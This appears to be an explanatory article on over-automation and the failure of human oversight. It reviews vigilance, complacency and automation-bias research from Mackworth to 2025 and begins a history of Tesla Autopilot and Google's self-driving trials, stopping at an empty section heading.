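# Over-automation and failures of human oversight: Tesla's driver assistance, Zillow's home buying and the research on complacency

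## Supervising a machine: basic ideas and early warnings, 1948 to 1983

Human oversight of automation means that a person watches a machine carry out a task and stays ready to step in. Pilots oversee autopilots this way, control-room operators oversee chemical plants and power stations, and drivers oversee cars that steer themselves. The arrangement assumes that the person will notice when the machine goes wrong and correct the problem in time, but quite often the person does not. Over-automation occurs when an organisation hands a machine more of a task than the remaining human checks can cover.

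Psychologists began to study the problem in radar operators during the Second World War. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter from the US National Academies, recounts that by 1970 the engineer Thomas Sheridan was describing a general shift in human work from active control to "supervisory control". Two American companies have since provided well-documented cases. The electric carmaker Tesla sells driver assistance that steers and brakes but requires the driver to supervise, and several drivers who relied on it have died in crashes. The property-listings company Zillow bought thousands of homes at prices that came largely from an algorithm, and gave up home buying in 2021 after heavy losses.

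### What a supervisor has to do

A supervisor must watch the system, notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, and take over in time. If a car that steers itself begins to drift towards a barrier, the driver has to be looking at the road, see that the drift is a fault rather than a correction, conclude that the car will not recover by itself, and turn the wheel. At 70 miles an hour, the car travels about 100 feet for each second this takes.

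Researchers have named four problems that arise when people supervise machines. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less often or less carefully than its possible failures warrant. A shopper who used to compare every receipt with the shelf prices, but stopped after a year without an error, has become complacent. Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice, or on its lack of a warning, instead of looking for evidence oneself. For example, someone might post a letter with "form" typed for "from" because the spelling checker underlined nothing.

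The vigilance decrement is the decline in a person's detection of rare signals the longer they keep watch. A lifeguard at a quiet pool is more likely to miss a swimmer in trouble an hour into the shift than in the first ten minutes. Unlike complacency, the vigilance decrement can occur without a machine. The out-of-the-loop problem is the slow or poor takeover by a person who has been watching a task instead of doing it. If a traveller is following a phone's directions across a strange city and the battery dies, they must first work out where they are.

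When a human check fails, it helps to ask how. The organisation may have removed the check, for instance by letting an algorithm's decisions take effect before anyone reads them. The person may be there but not paying attention. Or they may be paying close attention but be unable to help because they lack time, skill, information or the authority to overrule the machine. A remedy for one kind of failure may do nothing for another. An alarm can rouse a driver whose mind has wandered, but it doesn't help a clerk who has already seen the mistake and isn't allowed to correct it.

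### The levels of driving automation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, according to how the system and the person divide the work.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | At most gives warnings or brakes briefly in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Steers, or controls the speed | Does the rest of the driving |
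| 2 | Steers, accelerates and brakes | Watches the road throughout and remains responsible |
| 3 | Drives, under limited conditions | May look away, but must take over on request |
| 4 | Drives under limited conditions, and reaches a safe stop without help | Need not take over |
| 5 | Drives wherever and whenever a person could | Rides as a passenger |

The "limited conditions" are the system's operational design domain: the roads, speeds and conditions for which its engineers designed it.

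Level 2, or partial automation, causes most of the confusion. The driver's hands and feet may have almost nothing to do for many miles, yet the driver alone is responsible for spotting a stopped lorry ahead. Unlike a Level 3 system, a Level 2 system is not required to give notice when it needs a person, and may fail to brake without warning. The level also indicates little about quality, because a system that completes nearly every trip without help is still at Level 2 if the driver has to keep watching. The driver gives up the part of driving that keeps a person busy and is left mostly with monitoring.

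### Mackworth's clock

British aircrew hunting German submarines over the Bay of Biscay spent long flights watching a radar screen for small blips. They had extensive training and good reason to do well, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. In 1943 the British Air Force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025). He published the first results in 1948.

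In the test, as Shalev describes it in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, a six-inch pointer moved round a blank white face, one step each second, and participants had to report when it skipped a step. Shalev gives the rate as twelve skips in 20 minutes, or about one movement in 100, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* gives it as about twelve per half-hour, or one in 150. Some participants watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours separated by a half-hour rest.

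According to the summary in *Vigilance and Target Detection*, accuracy fell by about 10 percent after the first half-hour and then declined more slowly for the rest of the two hours. A rest after the first half-hour fully restored performance. Mackworth also tried two additions to the two-hour watch. In one, participants had to listen for a telephone message as they watched. This made them worse overall, but their detections rose sharply when the message came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review from Dalhousie University, attributes this benefit to the salient interruption. In the other addition, a second display showed an aircraft entering a supposed danger zone, where Mackworth had told participants beforehand to be on high alert and expect more signals. This made no difference, as the review also notes, so telling watchers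 how much is at stake seems to be a weak remedy.

Although the experiment is famous, accounts differ on how large the decrement is. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 later studies and concluded that the loss was small, came quickly and was essentially complete in about 35 minutes. It was larger where the eye had to keep moving or adjusting, which Teichner attributed to eye fatigue on top of any failure of attention. Teichner was also scathing about the evidence, objecting that almost every study left out some critical condition, that participants had too little practice, and that researchers who averaged detections over blocks of 10 to 30 minutes hid the period when performance changed fastest.

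The Dalhousie review reproduces three curves from different laboratories. In one, detections fell from near 85 percent to about 75 percent. In the other two, they fell from roughly 70 percent to a little above 50. These declines were moderate, but even the smallest raised misses from about 15 in every hundred signals to about 25, and people in all three laboratories missed a good many signals from the start.

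From the early 1960s researchers argued over whether a tiring watcher sees less or merely reports less. They borrowed signal detection theory, which treats every event as leaving an impression of some strength on the observer. Signals leave stronger impressions on average, but the two distributions overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between them in standard deviations:

d′ = (mean for signals − mean for non-signals) / standard deviation

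The criterion is how strong the evidence must be before the observer reports a signal. Detections can fall because sensitivity (d′) falls or because the criterion rises, in which case false alarms fall too. In 1963 Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found a rising criterion and no loss of sensitivity. The same year, Jane Mackworth and a colleague used a version of the clock and found that sensitivity did fall. Harry Jerison and Ronald Pickett suggested that the observer might instead have stopped attending to the display for a time. This is hard to distinguish from the other two explanations, since a person who is looking away reports neither true signals nor false ones. The recent work that Hemmerich and colleagues survey supports a stricter criterion and lapses of attention more consistently than a loss of sensitivity.

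*Vigilance and Target Detection* suggests that participants may adopt a stricter criterion because they are learning how rare signals are, not necessarily because they are lazy. Similarly, a driver whose car has corrected itself a thousand times has some reason to think that the next odd movement is nothing. The chapter also reports that people are less likely to detect a signal when signals are rarer. This is a problem for anyone supervising a reliable autopilot, which may go months between failures, while Mackworth's participants had a signal about every two minutes.

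Results from watching a clock face apply only partly to a cockpit or a car. Jack Adams and colleagues gave people complex displays with between six and 36 places where a signal might appear, and found that performance declined little or not at all over several hours, though people still missed signals. When later studies tried to make the task more demanding, the decline sometimes disappeared and sometimes returned. The half-hour figure is best read as applying to dull, simple watching.

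### Accidents on the flight deck

In *Flight-Deck Automation*, Wiener and Curry (1980) collected aviation cases that no laboratory could have staged, for NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency. In December 1972 an Eastern Airlines L-1011 was approaching Miami on a clear night when a landing-gear light failed to come on. The crew flew on at 2,000 feet under autopilot and began taking the light fitting apart. The autopilot disengaged and the aircraft entered a slow descending spiral. An altitude chime sounded, and a radar operator who saw the descent radioed an ambiguous question. The crew were awake and working hard on the light, but they never noticed that they were losing height, and the aircraft hit the ground.

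In a crash off Los Angeles, by contrast, the crew were attending to the engines but reached the wrong diagnosis, with little time to reconsider. Their aircraft, a twin-engine propeller Nord 262, had a device that sensed a loss of engine power on take-off and turned that engine's propeller blades edge-on to the air. It was meant to stop a hurried crew from shutting down the wrong engine. A broken hydraulic hose set it off on the right engine, which had lost no power. The crew then shut down the working left engine, and the aircraft came down in the Pacific with loss of life.

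Wiener and Curry knew of no accident in which investigators had cited a loss of flying skill, but instructors were already seeing it in pilots who used automatic equipment heavily. Many pilots had started switching off the autopilot occasionally to stay in practice. One training manager wrote in a letter that good first officers showed "inactivity or complacency" when they returned to the older Boeing 707 after as little as eight or nine months on the highly automated L-1011. The airline doubled part of their training time. The letter is one manager's account, not a measurement, but it is an early use of "complacency" in its present sense.

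They also made a guess about reliability that later became important. Operators of very unreliable equipment expect trouble and become good at handling it, while very reliable equipment seldom fails. Equipment in between may be the most dangerous, since it runs well enough for operators to trust it but fails too often to deserve that trust. They made this guess in 1980, and psychologists began to test it by experiment only in the 1990s.

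Wiener and Curry treated control and monitoring as separate things to automate, and did not argue against automation itself. They associated boredom, complacency and the erosion of competence with automating control. With the ground proximity warning system, the pilot flies and the machine does the monitoring, sounding an alarm when the aircraft is too near the terrain. The system became compulsory in the United States in 1974, and crashes into terrain then fell dramatically, despite false alarms that pilots complained about.

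### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the fullest early statement of the problem, though it is only five pages long. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, where operators control such things as temperatures and flows, and took further examples from aviation. She based her argument on other people's studies and reported no new experiment. The paper was still drawing attention nearly three decades later, when Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, went through case studies from three domains to see which of the ironies persisted.

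Bainbridge starts with the designer, who regards the operator as unreliable and tries to remove them. But designers also make errors, some of which cause operating problems. More importantly, designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator may be left with an arbitrary set of tasks that nobody chose to suit people's abilities, and with little support for doing them. Usually those tasks are monitoring the system and taking over when it fails.

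Operators need skill to take over from an automatic system, and that skill fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while a novice overshoots and corrects, making the output swing around the target. An expert who has only monitored for a long time may have become a novice again. When the readings swing, this person cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or their own last action was clumsy, and the extra corrections add to the workload. Knowledge also depends on practice, because people recall what they use often and learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never have had that experience.

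Operators also need to know the current state of the plant. Those who ran plants manually would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must suddenly step in after a failure has not had that time, and must either act on very little information or lose time gathering more. This is the out-of-the-loop problem, although it was not yet called that.

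Bainbridge cites Mackworth as evidence that monitoring is hard. She writes that it is "impossible" for even a highly motivated person to maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a source on which very little happens. That is stronger than the detection curves support, since people in those experiments went on catching half or more of the signals. But the difference may not matter in a plant where a single missed fault could be a disaster.

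Her other objection to monitoring is that the company installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, and now asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. This would be a problem even if the operator never stopped paying attention. A computer can weigh more factors, and weigh them faster, than a person can follow, so nobody can verify its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether a decision looks acceptable, and it is unclear how far to trust that judgement if the company brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough. The argument applies equally to an algorithm that prices houses and one that runs a boiler.

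Taking over from the machine is harder than routine work because something has already gone wrong and the usual actions may not work. The operator then needs to be more skilled and less burdened than average, but automation has tended to do the opposite. Between takeovers, the job is boring but carries great responsibility, and it gives operators no chance to acquire or keep the skills that responsibility requires. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift to stop operators from switching the process to manual.

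### Alarms, training and written procedures

Bainbridge wrote that rare events require alarms, "if necessary even alarms on alarms". But somebody still has to notice when the alarm system is broken, and the operator will not watch it closely if it has worked well for a long time. In a large plant, a mass of flashing red lights confuses people. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, until the fault is too large to contain. Wiener and Curry had described a Boeing 707 over the Atlantic whose autopilot disengaged so gently that the aircraft lost 30,000 feet before it recovered. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously and flag unusual movements in whatever they control.

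She also doubted methods of forcing operators to pay attention. Managers had long required operators to keep a log of readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Another common suggestion was to give operators more signals to catch. She thought it would be a mistake to do this by making the computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it.

She took training more seriously. Operators could control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, and where this was impossible, they needed a simulator. A crude simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but learning to react quickly and accurately requires a realistic, expensive one. Even a realistic simulator cannot reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated, so training for emergencies should teach general problem-solving strategies as well as set responses to known failures.

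Written procedures cannot cover every possibility either, so the company expects the operator to monitor them also and fill in the gaps. Bainbridge found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence.

She recommended matching the response to the time available. If stopping the process is simple and cheap, it should stop automatically. If it can safely run for several minutes while someone works out what is happening, a person can shut it down. If a failure unfolds within seconds, the response has to be automatic and reliable, and where engineers cannot achieve that and the consequences would be unacceptable, they should not build the process. For failures that unfold at speeds between these two, well-practised manual responses may give people some extra time. A Level 2 car fits this scheme badly, because failures on the road can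 unfold in seconds and the driver still has to respond.

She also considered having people keep doing the task with a computer's help. The studies available to her had mixed results. In one, performance got worse with computer advice because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the advice as well. In another, people did better by hand when they had only one thing to control, but better with an autopilot in a complex simulated cockpit, which suggests that such help is most useful when the workload is high. In any arrangement, the person has to know which tasks the computer is handling and how.

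Operators who deal with frequent alarms get practice during their normal work, but they get none when the automation hardly ever needs them. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may therefore need the greatest spending on operator training.

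## Experiments on complacency and automation bias, 1993 to 2025

Wiener and Curry relied on accident reports and pilots' letters when they suggested in 1980 that moderately reliable equipment might be the most dangerous kind. In the early 1990s, a group of psychologists led by Raja Parasuraman tested the idea by building a machine that failed on a schedule and counting how many of the failures people caught.

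### Steady automation and missed failures

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four half-hour sessions. Participants kept a moving target centred by hand and managed the aircraft's fuel while an automatic routine monitored the engine gauges and dealt with malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. For some participants, the routine's reliability was constant, either high (it caught about 88 percent of malfunctions) or low (about 56 percent). For others, it switched between high and low every ten minutes.

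After about 20 minutes, the groups began to differ in how many failures they caught. People with the constant routine caught roughly a third of its failures, while people with the changeable one caught about four-fifths. In a second experiment, participants had only the gauges to monitor, with no flying or fuel to manage. They caught nearly all the failures, whether the routine was constant or changeable.

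The second experiment separates complacency from the vigilance decrement. Mackworth's participants missed signals when they had nothing to do but watch. These participants monitored well when that was their only task and poorly when they had two others, so boredom is a poor explanation for the misses. The result also doesn't quite fit Wiener and Curry's guess about a dangerous middle range of reliability. The constant groups included people whose routine missed nearly half the malfunctions, too many to justify trusting it. The routine's steadiness seems to have caused the poor monitoring.

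Even the better routine failed several times a session, far more often than a good autopilot does. If people miss most failures that come every few minutes, they probably would not do better with rare ones, but the experiment did not test that.

### Slow takeovers

A supervisor who notices that automation has failed must then take over the task. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) studied this takeover in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. Their participants solved car navigation problems with an expert system, a program that applies rules to recommend a decision. The study compared five levels of automation, ranging from no expert system to one that chose and acted alone. At the three levels in between, the system offered advice, acted if the person agreed, or acted unless the person objected. Then the expert system failed and participants had to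 decide for themselves.

In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, people who had been working with automation took longer to decide for themselves than people who had been working by hand. The delay was associated with low situation awareness, meaning a person's grasp of what is happening around them and what it implies. People under full automation could still report the basic facts of the situation but were worse at saying what those facts meant for the task. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to a shift from active to passive processing, since people who watch a decision being made don't have to relate the facts to one another as they would if they were working it out themselves. The loss of awareness was smaller when operators kept some control over each decision.

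Bainbridge had predicted much of this, and the experiment added a comparison between degrees of control. But the experiment mainly measured time, and a few extra seconds matter much less when planning a route than when driving.

### Following the aid, and following its silence

In the same decade, Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied aids that advise or warn. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) defined automation bias in terms of two errors. An omission error occurs when a person fails to respond to a problem because the aid did not warn of it. A commission error occurs when a person follows the aid's instruction without checking it, or despite contradictory information.

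*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that compares people with and without an automated aid on the same events. Eighty students did eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They tracked a target with a joystick, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and responded when a gauge went into its red zone. Half of them also had an automated monitor that announced these events and told them what to do. Skitka told this group that the monitor could be wrong but that the gauges and map never were.

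The monitor failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of those six, or 41 percent, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3 percent. For six other events, the monitor gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, and almost a quarter of the students followed all six.

The aid was still useful. On the 88 events it handled correctly, students who had it gave 83.0 correct responses, about 11 more than the 71.9 from students without it. On the 12 events where it failed, they gave about six fewer. Over all 100 events, the scores were 88.7 with the aid and 83.7 without it. If an error on one of the 12 events did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as an error on one of the other 88, the students would have been better off without the aid. In a cockpit it may well do more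 harm, because there is no other safeguard against a fault that the warning system has missed.

The students relied on the monitor even though they underestimated it. On average they guessed that it announced 81 percent of events, when the true figure was 94 percent. Students who agreed that it let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and markers made more errors of both types.

Professional pilots behaved in much the same way. Mosier and colleagues tested 25 airline pilots with experience of "glass cockpits", which have computer screens in place of dials. In the simulator, the automation sometimes failed without warning, and the pilots missed about half of these failures. Every pilot who received a false engine-fire alert shut the engine down, even though the other engine readings stayed normal.

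Shutting down the engine on a single alert could be reasonable caution, because an airliner can fly on one engine and a pilot who ignores a real fire may lose the aircraft. It is harder to defend what the pilots said afterwards. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots explaining their decisions tended to "remember" confirming signs that had never appeared. These pilots apparently believed that they had checked, so an operator's account after an accident may not be reliable evidence that they cross-checked the automation.

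### Two people instead of one

Airliners carry two pilots partly so that each can catch the other's mistakes. Skitka tested whether a second person reduces automation bias in an experiment with 144students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, the pilot did the tracking and pressed the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch for events and also worked through up to 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

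Pairs did no better than individuals on either type of error. Across all the groups, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six bad instructions. If two people each missed 31 percent of events, the average here, and did so independently, both would miss the same event only about 10 percent of the time. The pairs showed no such improvement, presumably because both members relied on the same monitor and reported nothing when it gave no alert. Each may also have left the watching to the other, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites an earlier experiment in which people looking for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

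The arithmetic problems make the comparison a little unfair to pairs, since a co-pilot without another task might have caught more, but few workplaces employ a second person just to monitor. Skitka reports that automation bias also persisted among professional pilots flying in pairs in a NASA simulator study run alongside this one. That study did not test pilots flying alone, so the finding that two people are no better than one comes from the experiment with students.

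The same experiment tested some simple remedies. Skitka told some participants that they could verify the monitor's instructions, told others that they must, and taught a third group about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half the participants also saw the word "Verify" on the screen with every instruction. Neither the on-screen prompt nor the order to verify had any effect. The group taught about the errors followed 2.59 bad instructions on average, against 3.84 for those told only that they could verify, but made no fewer omission errors.

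### Complacency and bias as effects of attention

By 2010 there were enough such studies for Parasuraman and the German psychologist Dietrich Manzey to attempt a general account. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), they treated complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of how people distribute their attention.

The process begins when tasks compete for attention. A joystick or a fuel pump needs action every few seconds and an automated gauge needs none, so a busy person looks at the gauge less often. The automation usually works, and each uneventful stretch makes checking seem less worthwhile, so the person checks even less. When a failure then occurs between checks, they start checking more often only if they notice it or suffer its consequences.

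Automation bias develops similarly when an aid gives advice. The person already has an answer, so they stop searching and never check the gauge that contradicts it. But some people in these experiments did look at the contradicting information and followed the aid anyway. Parasuraman and Manzey thought they had looked at it without paying attention. A remedy that only checks where a person is looking could therefore miss this failure, a limitation that later became an issue in cars.

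Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) found some direct evidence among air traffic controllers. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, they gave controllers an aid that warned of aircraft on conflicting paths, and had it miss one conflict. Controllers who overlooked the conflict had looked at the radar display less than those who found it.

The account also explains why expertise gives so little protection. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in novices and experts alike, and concluded that simple practice does not cure it. An experienced pilot knows more about what can go wrong, but has also spent thousands of hours learning that the display is nearly always right. The pilot may therefore learn more from each check of the display without necessarily checking it more often. Instructions have limits too. After a single warning before the session, users repeatedly see the machine get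 things right, and even a person who fully intends to verify everything has to interrupt another task to do it. Putting a "Verify" label on every message does not help, because the label does not distinguish correct messages from incorrect ones.

Their abstract states that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That is slightly too strong if "prevent" means "reduce". In Skitka's experiment, students who learned about the errors made a third fewer commission errors than students with ordinary training, though they still followed more than two of six bad instructions.

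### More automation, fewer failures and worse recoveries

Automation can take over different parts of a job. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025) summarises a standard division into four functions: presenting information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. A system may do more or less within each function, from making a suggestion to acting without asking. Researchers call the combined amount across the four functions the degree of automation.

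*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pooled 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. As automation increased, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, but situation awareness declined and people coped worse when the automation failed. The harm was most likely to appear when a system went from helping people understand a situation to choosing the action for them. Researchers later called this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the taller the tree, the harder it falls.

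Whether the bargain is a good one depends on how often the tree falls. A simple formula makes the trade clear:

harmful failures = failure rate × share of failures that people miss

The figures below are illustrative and do not come from an experiment.

| System | Failures per 1,000 hours | Share missed | Harmful failures per 1,000 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unreliable, closely watched | 10 | 10% | 1 |
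| Reliable, unwatched | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| Reliable, half watched | 1 | 50% | 0.5 |
| Unreliable, poorly watched | 10 | 60% | 6 |

In the first two rows, engineers have removed nine out of ten system failures, but the public is no safer because the supervisor has stopped catching the ones that remain. A count of system failures alone would show a tenfold improvement.

The last row shows the opposite result. If people were already missing 60 percent of failures, a tenfold cut in failures reduces harm even if they stop watching and miss all that remain. Complacency cancels the gain only where supervision was good to begin with. It is therefore a weak argument against better automation in general, but a strong reason not to assume that people will still catch failures as reliably as they did before the automation improved.

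The formula also treats all failures as equally bad, though some are worse than others. The failures left in a very reliable system may be ones its designers never imagined, and a person who has not taken over for a year may do it badly. People may also use a more reliable system for more hours or in harder conditions, which raises the total even when the rate per hour has fallen.

### Objections from rational monitoring and real control rooms

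In *Monitoring, complacency, scepticism and eutactic behaviour* (2003), the engineering psychologist Neville Moray objected to the word "complacency", arguing that a missed failure does not show that the operator was watching too little. An operator with several displays has to divide their time between them, and should look least often at the one that seldom goes wrong. Even an operator who does this perfectly will miss some failures. To show that an operator was complacent, a researcher first has to work out how often an ideal operator would have looked, and most experiments had not done so. Moray called well-judged checking "eutactic", in contrast to both complacency and excessive scepticism.

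Suppose, for illustration, that a gauge stays in its red zone for ten seconds and then returns to normal. An operator who glances at it every 20 seconds will catch about half of such events. To catch them all, they would have to look twice as often, and spend that time away from something else. The extra looks are worthwhile only if

chance of finding a fault × harm avoided by finding it > cost of looking

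When faults become rarer, the left side shrinks, so a sensible person looks less often. On this view, the high miss rates in a very reliable system result from good judgement.

The argument is sound, but it does not excuse everyone in these experiments. In Skitka's study the gauges returned to normal after ten seconds, but students without the monitor still caught 97 percent of the six critical events. Students with the monitor missed far more of them, yet tracked the target no better and reported as much effort. If they had moved their attention to a more valuable task, their tracking should have been better. They also believed that the monitor missed almost one event in five, so by their own estimate they had good reason to check the gauges.

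Moray's point is most useful as advice to designers. If operators seldom check because checking is seldom worth the effort, reprimanding them will not change much. The designer has to make checking easier, make faults easier to notice, or build a system that doesn't need the check. Operators can also act rationally only on the risks they know about. A driver who has never seen the car make a serious mistake may reasonably but wrongly put the chance of one near zero.

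Another objection is that laboratory experiments may not reflect real work. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the lumberjack pattern among licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale control-room simulator and did not find it. Real operators work in crews, follow procedures and have years of training, while most participants in the pooled experiments had a few hours' practice on a simplified task. Jamieson and Skraaning therefore doubted that designers of real plants should rely on the trade-off.

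Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) replied that the control-room study was not a proper test, because the predicted harm appears when the automation fails and the study had not cleanly compared such failures with routine operation. A null result from a small number of crews cannot overturn a pattern across 18 experiments, but those experiments cannot show how large the effect is in a plant with alarms, colleagues and procedures. The cockpit studies fall somewhere between the two, since they used professional pilots and still found many errors.

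Vu and colleagues reviewed 52 papers from the journal *Human Factors* to examine how far findings about plane crashes and nuclear accidents apply to partly automated clerical work. Most of the research concerned people operating equipment, often in an emergency. A clerk or a property valuer usually has hours to think, so being slow to take over from the automation should matter less. Loss of skill and unread warnings could matter just as much, but the experiments described here do not show whether they do.

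### Remedies in the laboratory

Since people check an automated aid less after it has performed well for a long time, one obvious remedy is to let them see it make mistakes. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some of them saw the aid make mistakes during training, and the others only heard that it could. The experimenters then recorded which readings each person consulted before accepting a diagnosis. Those who had seen mistakes checked more, but still not everything they needed to. When the aid later gave a false diagnosis, the people who followed it had been checking the least.

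This fits the attention account well. People had learned from experience not to look, and a different experience in training partly reversed that. It is unclear how long the benefit lasts, because every correct diagnosis after training starts to reinforce the old habit.

Another approach is to hand the task back to the person from time to time. *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, a report for the US Navy by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, discusses this as a form of adaptive automation, in which the division of work changes with circumstances. The hope was to keep the benefits of automation while reducing its drawbacks. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested it with the same sort of flight simulation as in 1993. After 40 minutes with the automatic engine monitor, people were missing most of its failures. Some then monitored the gauges themselves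 for ten minutes before the automation resumed. Afterwards, they caught significantly more failures than those who had relied on the automation throughout.

Ten-minute turns at doing the task by hand worked equally well whether everyone took one or only those who had been monitoring badly. The turns were short, and pilots who switched off the autopilot to stay in practice were already doing something similar. But the method requires a task that a person can safely do by hand, such as watching engine gauges, so it can't be used when an algorithm weighs thousands of cases at once.

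The evidence on accountability is mixed. Mosier and colleagues told some of their pilots they would have to answer for their performance, and it made no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable regardless checked more and made fewer errors. The researchers found this link only after the fact, and it may just mean that conscientious pilots both feel responsible and check their instruments. *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that students who expected to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors than those who did not.

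Perhaps the pilots could hardly feel more responsible, since their profession already holds them responsible for the aircraft. Whatever the reason, it would be unwise to expect much from reminding professionals that they are in charge. Accountability may still help if people must do something specific, such as justify a decision, instead of facing general blame for the outcome.

### When the aid is better than the person

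Most of this research examined people who went along with a machine when it was wrong. As decision aids improved, researchers ran into the opposite problem of people overruling a machine when it was right. Rieger, Onnasch and colleagues (2025) examined this problem and possible remedies in an IEEE journal article, *Why Highly Reliable Decision Support Systems Often Lead to Suboptimal Performance*. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, a popular article that draws on their work, gives an example in which experienced radiologists diagnosed about 60 percent of lung scan cases correctly and an AI system 80 percent. In studies of this sort, the aid usually improves the person's decisions, but the two together still do worse than the aid alone.

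Signal detection theory shows how this can happen. Recall that d′ measures how well an observer separates signals from non-signals. Suppose a person has a d′ of 1, an aid has a d′ of 2, and their errors are independent. If the person gives each source the weight it deserves, the best joint result is

d′ (joint) = √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.24

If the person weights both equally, the result is (1 + 2)/√2 ≈ 2.12, which is a little worse than the best possible result but still better than the aid alone. If the aid improves to a d′ of 3, the best possible result rises to 3.16, but equal weighting gives only (1 + 3)/√2 ≈ 2.83. The person's judgment, weighted as before, now makes the result worse than the aid alone. These figures are illustrative, and real people do not weight evidence so neatly.

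In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), 127 people did a signal detection task with and without a diagnostic aid, and the experimenters varied the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty. Performance with the aid consistently fell short of the best possible. The paper concludes that operators use aids less efficiently as the aids become more useful.

In-Mind offers several reasons. People underestimate good systems even after seeing their accuracy figures, and they take advice more readily from another person than from a machine. Most importantly, people responsible for a decision want to contribute to it, and approving the machine's suggestions does not feel like a contribution. Years earlier, students in Skitka's experiment had also underestimated their monitor but still relied on it.

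Workload probably helps explain why people sometimes rely on machines too much and sometimes overrule them too often. The complacency experiments gave people other tasks to attend to, and when Parasuraman's participants had only the gauges to watch, the complacency went away. Someone with a single decision to make has plenty of attention left to second-guess the aid. The division of labour also matters. *Context-Based Human Influence and Causal Responsibility for Assisted Decision-Making*, a 2025 paper in *Human Factors*, reports that people contributed less to the outcome when they supervised automated decisions than when the system only advised them.

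The remedies differ from those for complacency. Urging people to check more would make this problem worse, since each extra check is another chance to overrule a correct answer. In-Mind suggests that an aid should state which cases it tends to get wrong and show its confidence as low, medium or high, because people find percentages hard to use. A more ambitious proposal is to let the system decide the cases where it is confident and the person is known to struggle, and send the others for review. That requires detailed knowledge of where the system and the person each go wrong, which few organisations have.

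The measure of success also depends on the purpose of human oversight. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish three aims, each harder than the last: taking over when a system fails, detecting its errors, and achieving better results together than either person or system could alone. Endsley and Kiris tested whether people could take over, and Parasuraman's group tested whether they could detect errors. The research on highly reliable aids concerns the third aim, which a person can fail to achieve even while paying full attention. Good results from the machine alone don't show that any of these aims has been met. Researchers quoted in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) want organisations to test people and algorithms together, with the algorithm performing well, passably and badly.

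## Tesla Autopilot and the first fatal crashes, 2013 to 2020

Google encountered the problem of supervision before Tesla did. Beginning in late 2012, its self-driving car project lent Lexus cars to volunteers from other parts of the company. They drove to the freeway, settled into a lane and let the car drive that part of their commute. Google told them the technology was at an early stage and that they had to watch the road the whole time. They signed forms promising to do so and knew a camera in the car was filming them.

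The volunteers said the system made their commutes less tiring, but many did not keep their promise. Google's monthly report on the project for October 2015 describes one who turned round while the car was travelling at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop to charge a phone. John Krafcik, head of Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, told Reuters in 2017 that footage from 2013 showed people putting on make-up, handling their phones and, in one case, napping. Krafcik was describing the out-of-the-loop problem when he said they had lost track of what was happening around the car, which made it hard for them to take over.

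Google dropped the product and worked on cars that would not need a driver. It published anecdotes from the trial rather than counts, and a company that wants to sell driverless cars has a reason to stress the dangers of driver assistance. Still, a signed promise and a visible camera are stronger reminders to pay attention than most car owners get.

### How Autopilot drove and how it checked the driver

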